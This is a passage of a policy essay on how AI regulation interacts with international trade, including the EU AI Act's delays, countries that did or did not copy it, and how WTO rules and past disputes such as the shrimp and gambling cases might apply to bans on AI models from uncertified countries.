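But the EU had its own reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, and dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause. The choice of which duties to postpone is better evidence that American pressure was not the main cause. The postponed duties fall on many European makers and users of hiring software, medical devices and machinery. American pressure would more likely have led the EU to postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which affect American developers most. Those duties stayed in force, and the AI Office gained its enforcement power on schedule. It sent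 its first requests for information one month after Trump's tariff threat. Pressure may still have made the delay easier to agree on.

Threats can also make concessions harder. *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) argues that the White House's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 hardened European politicians against the United States, even as the two sides' AI governance policies gradually moved closer.

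### Countries that copied the EU, and countries that didn't

South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's, it puts extra duties on sensitive uses and makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Vietnam passed a risk-based law in December 2025, and Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill a year earlier.

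Other governments chose a lighter approach. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and contains no penalties, India published voluntary guidelines instead of a new law, and Canada's AI bill died when its parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Even the imitators seem to have copied only some of the rules, since Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to evaluate models in the other jurisdictions they compared.

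The AI Act gives foreign governments little reason to copy it to help their exporters. A Korean developer has to meet EU rules whether or not Korea has its own law, so $r$ is close to zero. Privacy law is different, because the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it recognises as adequate. South Korea gave its privacy regulator more independence in 2020 and won that recognition in 2021. The EU could offer something similar for AI by accepting safety tests that a recognised foreign regulator had supervised.

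China built a separate market before the AI Act existed, for reasons of political control and industrial policy, so the EU's rules can't have caused the split. They could deepen it slightly if Chinese developers left the European market, though Europeans could still download their models' weights.

### Protectionism and poorer countries

Governments often present protection for local companies as a safety measure. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (Wooster, 2026) makes this charge against EU digital rules in general. Wooster, writing for ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, notes that the Digital Markets Act applied to five American companies but only one Chinese service. American companies have also paid 83% of all GDPR fines, although they supply only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications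 services.

These figures don't show discrimination by themselves. American companies run most of the largest platforms in Europe, and many serve Europeans through Irish subsidiaries, whose sales inside the EU don't count as imports. Wooster also writes that Chinese competitors have no comparable burden at home, but Baidu's six-month wait for approval contradicts this. The compliance figures are more convincing. Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours on the Digital Markets Act, equal to 355 full-time engineers for a year.

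A better test for an AI rule is whether domestic and foreign developers of the same model have the same duties, and whether a foreign developer that meets them can actually sell. The AI Act passes the first part because its compute threshold applies equally to models trained in Paris and San Francisco. The American proposal to exclude Chinese models from government work fails both parts, although fear of espionage may justify it. A penalty tariff is more suspect than either, since members profit from charging it in Nordhaus's model.

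Poorer countries have a different complaint. They didn't write the standard, they may not have the staff to enforce it, and their small exporters can least afford to prove compliance. *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum* (Clausing, Elkerbout and colleagues, 2024) supports carbon border adjustments but raises concerns about disguised protectionism and the needs of lower-income economies.

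One reply for carbon is that poor countries' factories aren't necessarily dirtier. *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* uses data on individual steel and aluminium plants and finds no link between a country's income and how much its plants emit per tonne of metal. A clean mill in a poor country could therefore gain customers if it could afford to have its emissions verified. Similarly, a small AI developer's model may be safe, but the cost of proving it doesn't shrink much with the size of the company.

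Another reply is to exempt the poorest countries until they reach middle income, as Nordhaus proposes. This would do little harm in AI today, because hardly any of them train leading models. But a foreign developer could move its legal seat or its training there, so the exemption would have to cover only local companies.

Rich countries could also share the money. *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements* proposes a global fund to redistribute trade-linked carbon revenue, and estimates that this could support carbon prices of up to $119 a tonne and halve global emissions. The Belfer Center's *Leveraging Border Carbon Adjustments for Climate Finance* proposes new funding for cleaner production in developing countries alongside the EU's charge. A safety requirement for AI raises no revenue to share, so rich countries would have to pay for testing laboratories and trained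 regulators from their ordinary budgets.

Most poor countries will buy AI rather than sell it. If developers respond to European rules with one safer model for everyone, these countries get the benefit without paying for a regulator. They also get any higher prices or refused requests that come with it, on terms set by European voters. If developers make two versions instead, poor countries may get the less safe one, and few have a market large enough to reject it.

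## What world trade law allows

A government that objects to another country's conditions on AI sales can also complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members have accepted limits on how they restrict one another's trade. Most of the WTO's rules date from the mid-1990s, and none mentions AI. A country could probably defend putting every model through the same safety tests, but it would have a much weaker case for banning every model from certain other countries.

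### Is an AI model a good or a service?

The WTO has separate agreements for goods and services. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods and generally forbids import bans, and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) adds rules about product standards. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is looser, because a government has to open its market, and treat foreign firms no worse than domestic ones, only in the sectors where it has promised to do so.

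*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that classifying generative AI in general as a good is untenable, and analyses national AI rules under a services framework. That approach suits a hosted model but is harder to apply to a weights file and doesn't work for a robot.

| Form of AI | What crosses the border | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Questions and answers | Service |
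| Weights on a hard drive | A physical object | Good |
| Downloaded weights | A file | Disputed, probably a service |
| Robot with a built-in model | A machine | Good |
| Robot that relies on a hosted model | A machine, then data and answers | Both |

If Z.ai posted a hard drive containing GLM-5.2 to a customer in Brazil, it would be exporting a good. If the customer downloaded the same file instead, it is less clear whether that would be trade in a good or a service. According to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), the EU has long held that electronic transmissions can be services. But a download isn't much like a service, because the developer does nothing for the user afterward. Justice Smith's view that a download can be an import concerned British copyright law, so it doesn't settle the question under WTO law.

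The EU prefers to apply GATS even to services that companies can also supply as physical products. Sekine (2024), who analyses the AI Act under trade law, gives the example of AI navigation, which a driver can buy as a phone app or as a separate device. This preference is slightly awkward for the EU, because the AI Act mostly regulates AI systems as products and requires the CE mark on high-risk ones.

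Robots are goods, and IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* points out that a tariff on a robot also falls on the AI inside it, because the price includes the software.

### A ban on models from uncertified countries

Suppose a country with strict AI rules bans models from any country that lacks a safety certificate, as Trager and colleagues propose. A Brazilian developer's model has passed all the tests the strict country requires of its own developers, but the ban still covers it because Brazil has no certificate, and Brazil complains to the WTO.

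The most obvious obstacle is the most-favoured-nation rule in GATT and GATS, which requires a member to treat like products or services from all other members equally. The strict country breaks this rule if it admits models from certified countries while blocking similar ones from uncertified countries. The rule still applies if AI is classed as a service, even in sectors that a government hasn't promised to open, apart from exemptions that it listed in advance.

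The strict country could reply that models from certified and uncertified countries aren't "like" products. WTO judges look mainly at whether products compete. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, considers likeness one of the difficulties in applying trade law to AI, but here the Brazilian model has passed the same tests and would compete for the same customers.

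If the model is a good, the TBT agreement may apply too. It allows mandatory standards for a product's characteristics and related production methods, as long as they restrict trade no more than necessary for an aim such as safety. A safety test fits this description fairly well, and *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) reports that governments already notify AI rules to the committee that oversees the agreement. *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* ("Legal challenges of the EU AI Act for the WTO's TBT Agreement"), by a South Korean trade official (고, 2026), objects that the agreement assumes tangible goods that stay the same, while AI changes over time. For example, a developer could update its model a week after the test.

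The ban fits the TBT agreement much less well than a test does, because it depends on the developer's government, not the model. In a 2014 dispute over seal products, the WTO's appeals judges held that EU rules about who had hunted a seal, and why, did not set product characteristics. If they saw the ban the same way, the strict country would have to defend it under GATT's general prohibition on import bans.

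International standards would improve the strict country's legal position. The TBT agreement presumes that safety rules based on them don't restrict trade unnecessarily, and Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could write them. But in 2012 the appeals judges refused to recognise the organisation behind a dolphin-safe tuna standard as an international standards body, because countries could join only by invitation. Rules based on the standards of an AI club that kept rivals out probably wouldn't get the presumption either.

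If the model is a service, the outcome also depends on the strict country's trade commitments. Soprana's doctoral thesis, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the example of AI that assesses students. Italy has committed to admit secondary-education services supplied from abroad, but Finland hasn't. The same EU rule could therefore put Italy, but not Finland, in breach.

Where a government has made such a promise, GATS forbids it from limiting the number of suppliers, and a complete ban can count as a limit of zero. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, uses this argument against a draft EU cybersecurity certification scheme that would require foreign suppliers to have a local presence. Sekine thinks the AI Act could conflict with the same provision, because regulators can keep non-compliant systems off the market. The argument seems weaker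 against the Act, because any developer can meet the Act's requirements, whereas the Brazilian developer can't give Brazil a certificate.

### The necessity test

A country that breaks these rules can still rely on exceptions. GATT and GATS both allow measures that are necessary to protect public morals, life or health, and GATS adds public order. Trager and colleagues list four things that WTO judges consider when they decide whether a measure is necessary:

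1. the importance of the public interest that it protects
2. its contribution to that aim
3. how much it restricts trade
4. whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

Protecting people from dangerous AI is clearly important. The ban's contribution to that goal is more doubtful, since excluding a model that has passed the tests makes nobody safer, and people in the strict country can still download open-weight models. The ban also restricts trade as much as any measure could, and the obvious alternative is to test the Brazilian model and admit it if it passes.

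The strict country's best reply is that it can't test the model thoroughly enough without access to its internal workings, which Brazil may want to keep secret. If Brazil blocked that access, testing would no longer be a real alternative to the ban, which would then be easier to defend. The reply would fail if the developer offered access and Brazil allowed it.

Even a necessary measure must satisfy the opening clause of the exceptions, known as the chapeau, which rules out "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" and disguised restrictions on trade. This clause is the most serious obstacle to a ban on countries.

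### The security exception

The strict country might claim that its national security is at stake. WTO members can take action they consider necessary for their essential security interests, but for most civilian AI the relevant clause applies only in "time of war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel, the first-stage court, ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges must decide for themselves whether such an emergency exists. If one does, the government only has to show a plausible link between the measure and its security.

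Soprana's thesis argues that an "AI race" probably wouldn't qualify as an emergency, because political or economic differences between countries aren't enough. Sekine also doubts that the EU could use this clause to defend the AI Act in peacetime, but notes that a later panel didn't think an emergency had to involve defence or military interests. A major cyberattack by another state would be a stronger basis than commercial rivalry.

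Trager and colleagues quote the exception's broad wording but don't discuss its emergency requirement. They also mention that it covers duties under the UN Charter. A Security Council resolution against dangerous AI could create such a duty, but the United States and China could each veto it.

### What the shrimp and gambling disputes imply for AI

The United States once had a scheme very similar to the hypothetical ban. A 1989 law barred wild shrimp from countries that the American government had not certified as protecting sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body, accepted the aim of conserving turtles but ruled that the United States had applied the ban unfairly.

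The United States had required other governments to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with others. It had also turned away shrimp from boats that used turtle-safe nets if their country had no certificate. The Brazilian developer is in the same position as the owner of one of those boats.

The American government kept the scheme but agreed to certify countries with different programmes that were comparably effective. It also let in individual shipments of turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries. Malaysia challenged the revised version and lost in 2001. A country that wants to certify AI regulators could likewise accept different laws that achieve similar results, negotiate with every country concerned and let developers from uncertified countries apply on their own.

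Letting developers apply on their own would be fairer but, like recognizing company certificates, it would remove much of the pressure on foreign governments. Trade law is therefore least likely to allow the most effective version of the scheme.

The dispute also shows why a rule about how a product is made is harder to defend than one about what it does. Shrimp from a turtle-safe boat is the same food as any other shrimp, so a customs officer can't tell them apart, and WTO judges may well treat them as "like products". The harm to turtles also happens outside the importing country, which makes the rule look like an attempt to govern another country. A country that refuses an AI model because it helps users make weapons is objecting to the product itself and to a danger in its own territory.

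Many AI rules fall between these cases. A ban on training with unlicensed photographs concerns only how the developer made the model, which may behave the same whether or not the developer paid for the pictures. A safety test takes place during development, but it is meant to show how the finished model will behave. WTO members are also used to rules about how people provide services. For example, governments require surgeons to have certain training because patients can't easily judge a surgeon's skill.

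The gambling dispute, which was about a service, began when Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean country with a large online betting industry, challenged American laws against remote gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body found that the United States had promised, apparently by accident, to open its gambling market, and that its ban amounted to a quota of zero. The judges accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order. The American defence still failed under the chapeau, because another law seemed to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

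An AI rule could fail for the same reason if the strict country exempted its own developers, for example by letting a favoured local company skip tests that foreign developers with similar models had to take. The AI Act is safer in this respect because its duties don't depend on where the developer is.

### Trager and Soprana on the chances of success

Trager and colleagues conclude in a legal appendix that import controls on AI are compatible with trade law in principle. They expect controls that follow international standards and reduce the risks to pass the necessity test, and they think trade law's exceptions "arguably" cover production methods as well as finished products.

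Soprana's 2024 article is more cautious, even about a milder measure, the AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring and the manipulation of vulnerable groups, which apply to everyone. It finds that these bans could conflict with GATS and the TBT Agreement by restricting market access and discriminating between like products.

A measure can conflict with a basic rule, as Soprana warns, and still qualify for an exception, as Trager and colleagues expect, so the two analyses don't directly contradict each other. But Soprana's thesis gives a reason to doubt that an exception would apply, since by 2022 no government had met the chapeau's conditions in a GATS dispute. Few disputes had reached that stage, so this record is only weak evidence about the next one. Sekine is more hopeful and concludes that the AI Act can be consistent with WTO rules, with the necessity test as the hardest requirement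 to meet.

The appendix is convincing about testing but too optimistic about the import ban. It says that much depends on how governments design the controls, but Trager and colleagues' own design excludes careful developers because of their governments' failures. The appendix doesn't discuss the shrimp case, in which the Appellate Body objected to exactly this kind of exclusion.

### Customs duties on downloads and subscriptions

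In 1998, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They renewed the promise every few years until it ended in March 2026 at a ministerial conference in Cameroon. Jose explains that Brazil and Türkiye wanted to extend it for two years, while the United States wanted nearly five. Türkiye later said it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the WTO's General Council met in October without reaching a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

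Sixty-seven WTO members are implementing an agreement on electronic commerce that permanently bans such duties among them, and 23 had signed a separate statement to the same effect by May. Members disagree about the agreement's status. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that China and Singapore defend the agreement. The same blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for formally accepting the agreement, while the EU defended her right to do so.

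The lapse doesn't affect safety tests, because they aren't customs duties. It removes one obstacle to a border charge on AI, although a country may have made the same promise in another agreement. Jose cites an analysis of American tariff deals with nine trading partners. Several of the deals include a permanent ban on digital duties. The United States also sought commitments on market-access conditions and equal treatment of American digital products, so a partner's AI rules could conflict with one of these deals even if the WTO would allow them.

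A duty on AI would be hard to collect anyway. Customs officials would have to decide where a model came from, when it entered the country and what it was worth. Jose notes that no member charged such duties even though the WTO couldn't enforce their promise not to, and thinks the practical difficulties were probably the main reason. Indonesia created a customs category for downloaded software but set the rate at zero. A duty charged as a percentage of price would raise nothing from open weights that are free.

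### Demands for source code

Several trade agreements bar governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of selling it. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that Britain joined in 2024, has such a clause for mass-market software. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada also protects algorithms, but it lets regulators demand code for a specific investigation or inspection.

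Source-code clauses in trade agreements could limit an AI safety rule that required every developer to hand over its code before a launch. A regulator that asked for the code after an accident would have a stronger legal position. Before the Commission proposed the AI Act, a study described by graces.community warned that a WTO agreement on electronic commerce could endanger the EU's plans to regulate AI. The negotiators later left a source-code clause out of the agreement, which 67 members are now applying.

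It is unclear whether the clauses protect a model's weights, because training produces them and no programmer writes them. Many safety tests need neither weights nor code, since testers can query the model through an API. A country can also negotiate terms that protect its right to test. Sekine describes a footnote in a 2024 agreement on data flows between the EU and Japan that allows either side to require certification of AI before anyone sells or uses it.

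### Russia's case against the carbon border charge

Russia began a WTO dispute over CBAM in May 2025 by requesting consultations, in which the two sides try to settle before the complainant asks for a panel. The case could become the most important test of whether a country may charge for imports based on how they were made.

CBAM has some of the flexibility that the original shrimp ban lacked. A clean steel mill in a country without a carbon price can prove its own emissions and pay less, so it isn't penalized for its government's choices the way the Brazilian developer is. CBAM's default emissions values are harder to defend because they depend partly on the country. A ruling on CBAM would be only partly relevant to AI safety tests, because they have no equivalent of the carbon price that European factories already pay.

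### What a ruling is worth without an appeals court

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A panel's ruling becomes binding only after WTO members adopt it, which they can't do while an appeal is pending. The losing side can therefore leave a case unresolved by appealing. The EU did this in 2020 after losing parts of an anti-dumping case to Russia.

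To get around the problem, the EU, Britain, China, Japan, Brazil, Canada and some other members have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled for the EU on important points in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad. If the strict country in the example were Canada, Brazil could therefore get a final ruling against it. The United States hasn't joined, so it could block a ruling against itself.

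A final ruling doesn't force a country to change its law. If the country doesn't comply, the winner can usually get permission to restrict trade in return, but this is worth little to a small country. After the United States failed to comply in the gambling dispute, Antigua asked for the right to retaliate up to $3.4 billion a year. Arbitrators allowed $21 million, and the United States never opened its market to Antigua's betting sites.

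Large economies can also impose tariffs without waiting for the WTO, as the US has threatened to do against the EU. A WTO ruling matters most to governments that want a reputation for keeping their agreements, and to smaller countries that can't make such threats.

Governments settle many complaints without a ruling. Members raised 241 trade concerns in the WTO's council for goods between 1995 and May 2026 and reported 35% of them fully or partly resolved, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). The Brazilian developer could benefit more from talks that won it the right to apply for its own certificate than from a legal victory several years later, when its model would be long out of date.
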